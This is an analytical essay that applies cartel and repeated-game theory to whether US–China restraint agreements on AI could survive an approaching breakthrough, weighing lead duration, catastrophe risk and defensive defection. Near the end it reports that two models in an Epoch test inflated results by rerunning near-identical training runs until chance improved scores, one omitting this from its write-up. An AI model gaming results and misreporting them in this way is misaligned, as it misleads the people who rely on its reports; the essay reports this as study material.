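Prices in the high-margin industries did move slightly against the business cycle. When manufacturers used 10 percentage points more of their capacity, these prices rose about 1.3 percentage points more slowly. In concentrated industries with low margins, prices rose about 1 point faster, although that estimate was imprecise. This pattern fits Rotemberg and Saloner's model, in which firms cut prices jointly, better than a wave of price wars would have. But prices in the high-margin industries also responded slowly to everything,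 and Domowitz and colleagues thought this might matter more than collusion.

Expectations seem to matter in petrol retailing too. A 1996 study by Severin Borenstein and Andrea Shepard found that petrol stations' margins depended on where demand was heading as well as on its current level. Mariuzzo and Walsh say their railroad results repeat this finding.

Account books and letters can show things that price data don't. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion*, used the records of a cartel of bromine producers from 1885 to 1914. The cartel's success depended on many of the factors in the models, including how heavily firms discounted the future, what they could find out about each other and what they expected their rivals to do. Successful cartels also work hard to avoid having to punish anyone. Many set up joint sales agencies, or have members report regularly to each other or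 to an outsider, so that cheating is discovered early and honest firms can clear themselves.

### Today's gain against tomorrow's loss

The theories differ about when cooperation is weakest, but where the parties can see what is happening they share one condition. If a breach would end cooperation for good, a party complies as long as

t₀ − c₀ ≤ δE[c₁ − r₁] + δ²E[c₂ − r₂] + …

The subscripts count periods from now, and E is the party's expectation when it chooses. The left side is today's temptation, and the right side is the continuation value. Rotemberg and Saloner let only the left side vary. Haltiwanger and Harrington let both vary, and Fabra showed that a shortage of capacity can shrink the right side by raising r, the payoff a cheater can still earn after cooperation ends. Green and Porter's firms face a different problem, because they can't tell whether the others have complied.

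The continuation value can fall without a boom. *Cyclical Markups* points to higher rates of return, which make money now worth more relative to money later, and to pessimism about the future. Both make firms less worried about punishment.

A loss of confidence can do more damage than a large temptation. In the two-country example, where the continuation value is 18, the agreement would survive if the temptation briefly rose from 2 to 15, provided both sides expected a return to normal afterwards. It would fail if the temptation stayed at 2 but both sides came to believe the agreement had only an even chance of lasting each period, because the continuation value would drop to about 1.6.

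Expecting cooperation to break down can cause it to break down. Rotemberg and Saloner thought this had happened among the railroads. The two long price wars they identified each began around January. They suggested that by midwinter the companies could judge from the thickness of the ice how late the lakes would open to shipping, and so whether there would be a price war in the spring. A company that expected one had little to lose by cutting its price in January.

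## How does an approaching AI breakthrough differ from a boom?

A country close to an AI breakthrough resembles a cartel member in a boom, because each has more than usual to gain by breaking its agreement. But Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel survives booms because they are temporary and visible to every firm, the gains from cheating are only financial, and the other firms can still punish a cheater afterwards. An AI breakthrough might differ in all four ways.

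| | Boom in a cartel | AI breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Demand returns to normal | The lead may be permanent |
| Visibility | Every firm sees it | Perhaps only the developer sees it |
| Reward | Profit | Military and political power as well as profit |
| Retaliation | Rivals can sell at cost from the next period | Rivals may be unable to respond |
| Danger to the defector | Lost future profit | Possibly a catastrophe for everyone |

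A firm in a boom has to resist the temptation to cheat only until demand falls. For a country approaching a breakthrough, the temptation may keep growing if the research that the agreement still permits keeps bringing the breakthrough closer.

Cartel members can cut their price together in a boom because they all see it. A country's own researchers would probably learn of a breakthrough before anyone abroad did, so its temptation to abandon restraint could jump without its rival noticing. Spying may not give the rival the same knowledge. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay on relations between AI powers, expresses doubt that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

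The researchers could also be wrong. In a boom, a firm can count its orders, but a laboratory has to guess from tests how far it is from a breakthrough. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the American research organisation RAND (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whatever it can really do. A mistaken forecast could therefore end an agreement as easily as a correct one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), however, suggests that some doubt can help. It models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Confidence that superintelligence was within reach encouraged the states to race, while moderate uncertainty widened the range of conditions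 in which a pause made sense.

Victory also has no market price. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, express its value as a multiple of what a country gets from keeping the agreement. They put the multiple between 2 and 10 for a government that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 for a government that mainly wants to keep what it has. They settle on 1.5 as a reasonable figure, but how much a lead would bring is in dispute.

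### When the game may end

A cartel that gets through a boom can expect to go on trading. A breakthrough could instead end the game, because what the two sides did afterwards would no longer affect the outcome. Suppose this happens with probability h in each period. As with an agreement that may not outlast an election, the discount factor then falls, here from δ to δ(1 − h), and restraint survives as long as

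δ(1 − h) ≥ (t − c) / (t − r)

With a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, h can rise to 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44 percent. That looks like a generous margin, but the continuation value shrinks long before h gets there. In the two-country example, where the temptation is 2, it falls like this:

| Chance that the game ends each period | Effective discount factor | Continuation value |
|---|---|---|
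| 0% | 0.90 | 18.0 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 8.5 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.6 |

The first 10 percentage points of h remove more than half of it. An agreement that could have withstood a temptation of 15 would now fail at 9. An approaching breakthrough is likely to raise the temptation and h together, so the agreement may fail well before h reaches 44 percent.

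A faster response also helps here, because it shortens the period in which a breakthrough could come before countries respond. A 60 percent chance of a breakthrough per year is too high for countries that need a year to respond, but it comes to about 20 percent per quarter, which countries that respond within three months could tolerate.

The formula assumes that the end of the game affects both sides equally, whatever they did before it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) drops that assumption. In every round, two countries choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. In any round, one of them may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for people in most mental work, and this ends the game. The first to build it gets a larger payoff, and a country that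 accelerates alone is more likely to be first.

Let G be the amount that accelerating alone adds to a country's expected payoff if AGI arrives in that round. Let k be a cost that falls on both countries if AGI arrives while either is accelerating. If any breach leads to a permanent race, Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint becomes, in the notation used here,

(1 − h)/h × (c − r) + k ≥ hG + (1 − h)(t − r)

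The fraction (1 − h)/h is the average number of rounds before AGI arrives. The left side is therefore what each country would lose in a permanent race, and the right side is the extra a defector gains in the first round, before its rival accelerates too. The model leaves out ordinary impatience, so with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 and no advantage in being first, restraint holds until h reaches 50 percent. If G is 10, the limit drops to 26 percent. A shared cost of 2 raises it to 33 percent, and a shared cost of 10 makes restraint worthwhile at any h.

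### When the rival can't answer

One supporter of racing, quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that nobody could build a rival system in time to retaliate: "They win and you lose." Gan (2026) builds this idea into a model of a pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where a breakout that the rival fails to detect in time is "absorbing", meaning that no punishment can follow it.

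Suppose a defector succeeds unanswered with probability p and gets T. Otherwise the rival responds in time, and both end up in an open race worth R. Defecting is then worth pT + (1 − p)R on average, compared with C for keeping the agreement. Restraint holds while

p ≤ (C − R) / (T − R)

If C is 10, R is 4 and T is 16, the limit on p is 6/12, or 50 percent. If T rises to 28, the limit falls to 6/24, or 25 percent. If T is 100, it is about 6 percent. However large the prize, defecting isn't justified if the chance of success is low enough, but the parties may not be able to detect breaches well enough to keep p that low.

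Detection doesn't have to be nearly certain to deter a breakout if the prize is modest. In Gan's main example, C is 2.5, T is 3.2 and R is 1, so the limit on p is 68 percent, and a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is enough. But a country that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three, so inspections that make cheating unprofitable on average may still give little protection against a government that has miscalculated.

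The threat to race also has to be credible. In Gan's example, a country that discovers a breakout gets a payoff of 1 by resuming development and 0.6 by waiting, so it resumes. If that country were too far behind to gain by racing, the defector would have no reason to fear detection.

The losing side might still be able to retaliate in other ways. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike, because the attacker couldn't rehearse the operation under real conditions and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion. It is much less clear that the country could use nuclear weapons to enforce a limit on computing power, since few governments would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a training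 run.

### When both sides can date the end

Suppose two countries in a prisoner's dilemma know that the game will end after exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, they have no future cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this in the ninth round, so they have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and to every round back to the first. Game theorists call the reasoning backward induction and the collapse of cooperation unravelling. In theory, cooperation collapses just as completely if the game has a known end after a thousand rounds.

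This can happen even if the game doesn't end. If both countries expect h to pass 44 percent for good in 2032, they know that restraint will fail that year. They then have no future restraint to protect in 2031, so it fails that year too, and for the same reason in 2030. In the example, the agreement survives a constant 20 percent chance per year that the game ends, which gives an average wait of five years, but it collapses at once if both sides know that the game will end in exactly five years. The railroads may have behaved this way on a small scale when they expected a price war in the spring and began it in January.

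People in experiments only partly follow this logic. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. Players gradually learned to cooperate until a late round and then defect for good. With experience, they began defecting earlier, as backward induction predicts, but this change could be very slow. When the researchers simulated much longer experience, some cooperation remained in games whose payoffs favoured it.

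In two-round games, almost nobody cooperated, even in the first round, but in games of eight or ten rounds, first-round cooperation increased with experience. People may be unable to reason backwards through so many steps, or the difference could arise because a longer game offers more rounds of profitable cooperation for the same initial risk. Embrey and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the number of rounds while holding the value of cooperation constant, and first-round cooperation remained similar.

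Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed 94 people who played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The typical first defection came earlier in the game over several days, then settled after about a week. Mao and colleagues classed roughly 40 percent of the players as "resilient cooperators", who didn't join the shift toward earlier defection.

Such people can also change how selfish players behave. As Embrey and colleagues recount, David Kreps and three co-authors showed in 1982 that cooperation can be rational in a game with a known end if each player is unsure what kind of opponent it faces. A selfish player whom others might mistake for a reliable cooperator gains by acting like one until the end is near. Andreoni and Miller tested this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) by varying whether players could build a reputation and whether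 they thought their opponent might be altruistic. The results strongly supported the theory.

The experiments probably understate governments' reasons to defect early, because a player whose partner defects late loses only a little money, while a country whose rival does so in AI might lose its independence. But they probably also overstate the danger in another respect, because players in the laboratory learned to defect sooner by playing the game many times, and the United States and China will play it only once.

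Uncertainty about the date of a breakthrough weakens the reasoning that leads rivals to abandon restraint, because that reasoning starts from a known end. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a game in which one player is told the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. A player told 20 can't tell whether the game ends after 20 rounds or 25. Both players know that it will end, but they share no last round from which to reason backwards. Two governments with different forecasts for AI are in a similar position. Their restraint would lose this protection if a breakthrough came so close that their forecasts agreed.

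### When the prize endangers the winner

The comparison with cartels is too pessimistic in one important way. A country that rushes to build a very powerful AI could lose control of it and suffer the consequences along with everyone else, whereas a firm that undercuts its partners risks only its share of the cartel's future profits.

Suppose that breaking the agreement leads, with probability d, to a catastrophe that leaves both sides with nothing. Defecting is then worth only (1 − d) times as much as before, and the limit on p becomes

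p ≤ [C/(1 − d) − R] / (T − R)

With C at 10, R at 4 and T at 28, a danger (d) of 30 percent raises the limit from 25 to 43 percent. If d is above 1 − C/T, which is 64 percent here, defecting doesn't pay even when success is certain. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a trust dilemma, as long as each side would still rather race than be left behind.

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler version, in which the agreement is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and losing is worth nothing. They put the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 10 percent, partly because the median respondent in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The first to defect would then need a better than 74 percent chance of winning, or 56 percent if winning were worth 2. If winning were worth 1.5, a chance of catastrophe above one third would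 deter even a country that was sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as 1/1.5, or two thirds, but their own condition implies 1 − 1/1.5, or one third.) They acknowledge that defeat by a rival state is probably not as bad as a catastrophe, which would make defecting somewhat more attractive than their figures suggest.

The danger also depends on how far AI is ahead of safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms developing AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The model is about profit, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development.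 If both firms slow down to the speed of safety research, each gives up 0.5 in profit growth, whereas a firm that slows down alone gives up 1.

These two costs separate the possible outcomes. If the disaster rate for firms ahead of the safety line is below 0.5, they can't sustain restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, either restraint or a race can persist, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, a permanent race is no longer stable, because a firm would slow down for a time even if its rival didn't.

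High risk also makes restraint less vulnerable to secrecy. In the middle range of risk, restraint lasts only if the firms learn of each other's progress quickly enough. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, with a discount rate of 3, the longest tolerable delay is 0.27 units of time at a disaster rate of 0.75 and 0.61 units at a rate of 0.9. At a rate of 1 or more, restraint can survive any delay. But fear of disaster gives firms a better reason to stop early than to stop at the last moment. Firms that are level with each other pause only if they are not too far past the safety line. Beyond a certain distance they race, because they would lose too much growth while waiting for safety research to catch up and would still be exposed to the danger in the meantime.

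Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger of a race for superintelligence grows with the prize. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race for it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is less hopeful. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to his model made the rivalry less stable, and only cumulative risks to both sides could create conditions for cooperation.

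None of this restrains a government that trusts its own researchers to control what they build. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, but in their model two nearly level states still race if they fear a rival's victory more than the catastrophe. Each state also has the most to gain by cutting corners on safety when the two are nearly level.

Even rivals who agree about the danger may fail to stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange to introduce a model in which each firm wants to stop once the danger is high enough,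 but only if the other stops too. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may continue until disaster strikes.

The outcome also depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other will never stop. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In this middle range, better monitoring can make matters worse at first, because each firm then loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes fast enough.

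## Would a lead in AI be decisive enough to defect for?

A government would gain little by breaking a restraint agreement for a lead that its rival could erase within months. The temptation becomes overwhelming only if the lead brings a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized this term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using it to mean an advantage big enough for complete world domination.

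### How a short lead could be enough

Bostrom compared the leading project's head start over the next, which he expected to be months or a few years, with the time AI would take to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days, the leader will probably finish it before anyone else starts, and even a short lead is decisive. If it takes decades, other projects will have time to copy or steal what they need. If it takes months or years, the lead may or may not be decisive.

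Bostrom thought a fast rise was likely because of feedback. At first, people do nearly all the work of improving an AI system. Past a point he called the crossover, the system does most of the work itself, so each improvement speeds up the next. KatjaGrace (2014) qualifies this in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading-group discussion of the argument. Before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast as the leader.

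A lead of a given number of months is worth more the faster AI improves. Suppose the amount of research AI can do doubles at a steady rate, and the follower is on the same path some months behind.

| Time to double | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 5 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 128 times |

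With strong feedback, the doubling time would shrink. If the first doubling took six months and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, a project with a constant three-month lead would have twice its follower's capacity after nine months and 32 times as much before the end of the twelfth month.

The leader's starting size matters too. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. He agreed that a very fast change in capabilities would bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A superpower such as the United States, which already produces about a quarter of the world's output, would only have to triple its production to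 match everyone else combined.

A country could also use its lead to design weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could quickly give a country decades of military progress. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but a coalition with a 20-to-30-year technological lead beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost only 292 people. To gain 20 years on a rival within three months, though, a country would have to do military research about 80 times as fast as the rival. The coalition also had its aircraft and satellites in service before the war began, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

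Dominance through faster economic growth would take longer. If two economies start level and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 5 percent, the faster one needs almost eleven years to become ten times as large. Even if it doubled every year, it would need about three and a half years. The slower country would have time to copy whatever was working. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) nevertheless uses historical analogies to argue that a lead could become decisive without a sudden leap, though Kokotajlo describes this as, at best, one argument among many.

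### How long leads last now

The strongest American models are closed, so customers can use but not download them. The best models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, come from China. Their lag behind the closed models gives a rough idea of how soon others catch up.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November, because an open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. Several major open models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch.

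The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap is wider in hacking and cyber defence, which are closer to military power. On Epoch's cyber index, the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, lags by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten.

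On these figures, a defector could expect its rival to match its models within about half a year. A secret project might keep its lead for longer, partly because rivals can't study an unreleased product. The figures also compare public models, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Moreover, these companies are all racing, whereas a country that had kept to a pause would have to notice the breach and restart its work before it could begin to catch up.

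### Can AI extend its own lead?

A lead would last longer if the leader's AI could do the research needed to stay ahead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each was given 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, without internet access, and asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen.

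After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models whose training data probably included the human method still failed to match it fully, which suggests that AI has trouble implementing ideas as well as having them. A leader whose AI performs like this still depends on its human researchers to stay ahead. But the test covered only one invention, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

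*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the narrower skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight AI research problems to 20 models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts on each problem. A separate AI wrote all the code so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, although the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

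If that trend carried over to the largest projects, a developer three months ahead could run its research as if its chips were twice as fast as its rival's, which would help it extend its lead. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time they used, doubled only every 14.6 months. By that measure, a three-month lead gives an advantage of about 15 percent.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as often happens in real research, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. They didn't test whether AI can choose which problems are worth solving. On this evidence, AI can help a leader get more out of its computing power, but it can't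 yet supply the new ideas that would put the leader too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

### From software to power

The leader must also turn better software into economic or military strength. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's general index, so a lead on an index may not bring a comparable lead in practice.

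If AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, a country can remain competitive without being the first to develop it. Manufacturing adds further delay. Suppose a new kind of drone takes two years to design, test and build, and a rival gets equally good AI three months after the leader. If their industries are equally capable, the rival's drones will also arrive three months after the leader's.

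Having a better weapon for three months might be enough to win a war against a weak country. To dominate a nuclear power, the country in the lead would have to destroy or disable that power's nuclear forces within the three months. James Fearon doubts that even AGI could make such a strike reliable, and his reasons are stronger if the attacker has to prepare it in a hurry.

A lead in AI could take effect sooner in cyberattacks because they need no factories. AISI, the British institute, describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare by using the best models before the same abilities become widely available. A defector could use that time to attack. In April 2026, the institute observed in two closed models some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. But a country that had lost many of its computer networks might still be able to launch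 its missiles.

### The danger of winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and ask whether racing to build it would then make sense. The title refers to American proposals for an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme in 2024.

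They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it brought a very rapid leap in military capability and undermined nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other countries could keep up or intervene. But a rapid leap that undermined deterrence would also expose the leading country to three dangers.

While the project was under way, a rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories. The leader might avoid an attack by keeping the project secret, but the project's size would make secrecy difficult. The rival might also hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

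If the leader finished the system, it would have to control something that could defeat any army, after a leap too fast for its researchers to develop new methods of control. If it succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, so an American project to defend liberal democracy could end up destroying it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Their illustration, on the reading that fits their text, gives each side 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for advancing alone, 1 for an open race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, restraint is the better bet if the rival is at least 11 percent likely to hold back. This is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

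Their conclusion depends on what governments want. They assume that states care above all about their own security, and so would value the present balance of power almost as much as victory. A more ambitious government might not. Suppose it was sure to win if it advanced alone, but saw a 15 percent chance that winning would end in ruin. It would prefer mutual restraint only if it valued the present balance at least 85 percent as much as a safe victory. Otherwise it would be in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it knew the danger.

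A state that cares only about security may also race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because the risk of losing control is smaller.

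In that example, the United States would stop only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would hold back. The threshold was 11 percent in the earlier illustration because its payoffs made an open race almost as bad as defeat, whereas a country that has nearly finished expects to win safely nine times out of ten. An agreement can therefore require much more trust as one side gets close to finishing.

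The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman don't assume that governments would reason the same way about AI.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues calculated how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a self-interested state to pause. Four variables decide the outcome in their model:

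- The capability gap is the leader's head start. It determines each state's chance of winning if both pause or both race.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- Technological uncertainty, σ (sigma), represents doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. A higher value makes a head start, or the extra speed from racing, less likely to settle the result.
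- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, called L here, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. If W is 1, a safe defeat counts as zero.

A state that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses runs no such risk. Let b be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause as well when

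L ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × b − 1

If the rival races, a state still does better to pause when

L ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × b − 1

These formulas give the following thresholds for L:

| Position | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
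| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Always | 1.4 |
| Its rival, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, both states race if L is below 1.6. They face a trust dilemma if L is between 1.6 and 8.9, and each pauses whatever the other does if L is above 8.9. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty makes pausing easier. In the last two rows, if L is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but its rival races, because the rival would have little chance of winning if it paused.

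A pause in this model only delays the contest. One side eventually wins, so a state that pauses alongside a level rival accepts an even chance of defeat. It will do so only if it thinks a catastrophe would be much worse than losing. The security-minded state in Katzke and Futerman's example considers the two equally bad, so its L is 0, and it would race in all three level cases. Such a state might still accept an agreement under which nobody built superintelligence at all. Each state in the model also chooses only once, so neither can respond when the other breaks a pause.

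Roussel and colleagues believe governments are coming to see losing control of AI as more harmful. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed in Britain in 2023. They also cite President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety tests, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public concern doesn't show how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president who faces an election may put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest.

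Supporters of racing often argue against a pause by one side alone. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the think tank the American Enterprise Institute that such a pause would give China an enormous advantage. As evidence, the institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. For evenly matched rivals in the first row, the model supports this warning if L is below 8.9. A mutual pause could still make sense, because its threshold is only 1.6.

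### Does the temptation grow near the threshold?

If a country advances and its rival does not respond, the expected value to the country is T = (1 − d)V, where V is the value of a safe victory and d is again the danger of catastrophe. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10, a safe victory is worth 20 and the danger is 10 percent. T is then 18, and the temptation to defect, which is T minus the value of restraint, is 8. If researchers report that victory would be worth 30, T rises to 27 and the temptation to 17. If they also find that the danger is 60 percent, T falls to 12 and the temptation to 2. At 70 percent, T is 9, and the country does better to keep the agreement even if its rival would never respond.

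The risk of losing control of AI could rise or fall as a breakthrough nears. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be highest if AI improves fast enough to make a lead decisive. But researchers may learn to control a system by working with earlier versions, or at least believe that they have. The agreement is most likely to break down if a decisive lead seems close and the problem of control seems solved.

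Governments have to act on estimates of both, and the evidence can mislead them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In Epoch's test of invention, the models Sol and Fable 5 both inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Leaders who relied on such reports could think a breakthrough was closer than it was.

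Forecasts can also change a lot on limited evidence. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend, which is based on eight problems, into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe the exercise as a naive extrapolation.

One government that underestimates the danger is enough to start a race, even if another overestimates it. Suppose restraint is worth 10 and a safe victory 28, and each of two governments is sure it would win if it defected. Each will defect if it puts the danger below 64 percent. Suppose also that the true danger is 70 percent, but each government has a one-in-four chance of estimating it below 64 percent. If their errors are independent, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one defects.

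A government can also overestimate how long its lead would last. In the earlier breakout example, restraint is worth 10, an unanswered advance 16 and an open race 4. Leaders who see a 60 percent chance of succeeding before the rival can respond will value defection at 11.2, so they will break the agreement. If rivals catch up so quickly that the real chance is 10 percent, defection is worth only 5.2 on average, about half the value of restraint.

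## Why might a state that prefers restraint break it first?

A government that prefers to keep a restraint agreement may still break it out of fear that its rival is about to defect or make a breakthrough. This is defensive defection, and it can happen even in a trust dilemma, where a state values mutual restraint more than advancing alone.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state (C), advancing unanswered 8 (T), an open race 4 (R) and being left behind 0 (S). Let f be the probability, in the state's own judgment, that its rival will defect. Holding back is then worth

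10(1 − f) + 0f = 10 − 10f

and advancing is worth

8(1 − f) + 4f = 8 − 4f

The state complies as long as 10 − 10f ≥ 8 − 4f. This simplifies to 2 ≥ 6f, so f can be at most one third. Rewritten as a limit on f, the general threshold for a trust dilemma is

f ≤ (C − T) / [(C − T) + (R − S)]

Here C − T is what the state loses by racing against a rival that would have held back, and R − S is what it loses by holding back against a rival that races.

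If a breakthrough is so close that a state that starts late will never catch up, S falls to −6. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − f) − 6f, or 10 − 16f, so the state complies only if 10 − 16f ≥ 8 − 4f. The limit on f drops to one sixth. A state that sees a 25 percent chance that its rival will defect would have kept the agreement before but will now break it, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival and values victory no more than before.

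Fear of a catastrophe may not stop a state from accelerating. In the one-round version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, a state that expects its rival to accelerate faces the shared danger whatever it does, and holding back would only lower its chance of being first. In every version of the model, a state wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts an AGI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

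[I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance of destroying the rival's weapons before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10 percent, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to exceed 910. If D doubles, it has to exceed 1,810. Waiting preserves the peace, so a more destructive war makes waiting more attractive. In the paper's AGI race, waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, and D drops out of the calculation.

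That result is too pessimistic if a second state joining the race increases the danger. The model by Roussel and colleagues assumes it does, and in that model a state that fears catastrophe enough will pause even if its rival races.

### How doubt spreads

The rival is making the same calculation. If each government knows that the other has become quicker to defect, each has more reason to expect a defection, and therefore more reason to defect first.

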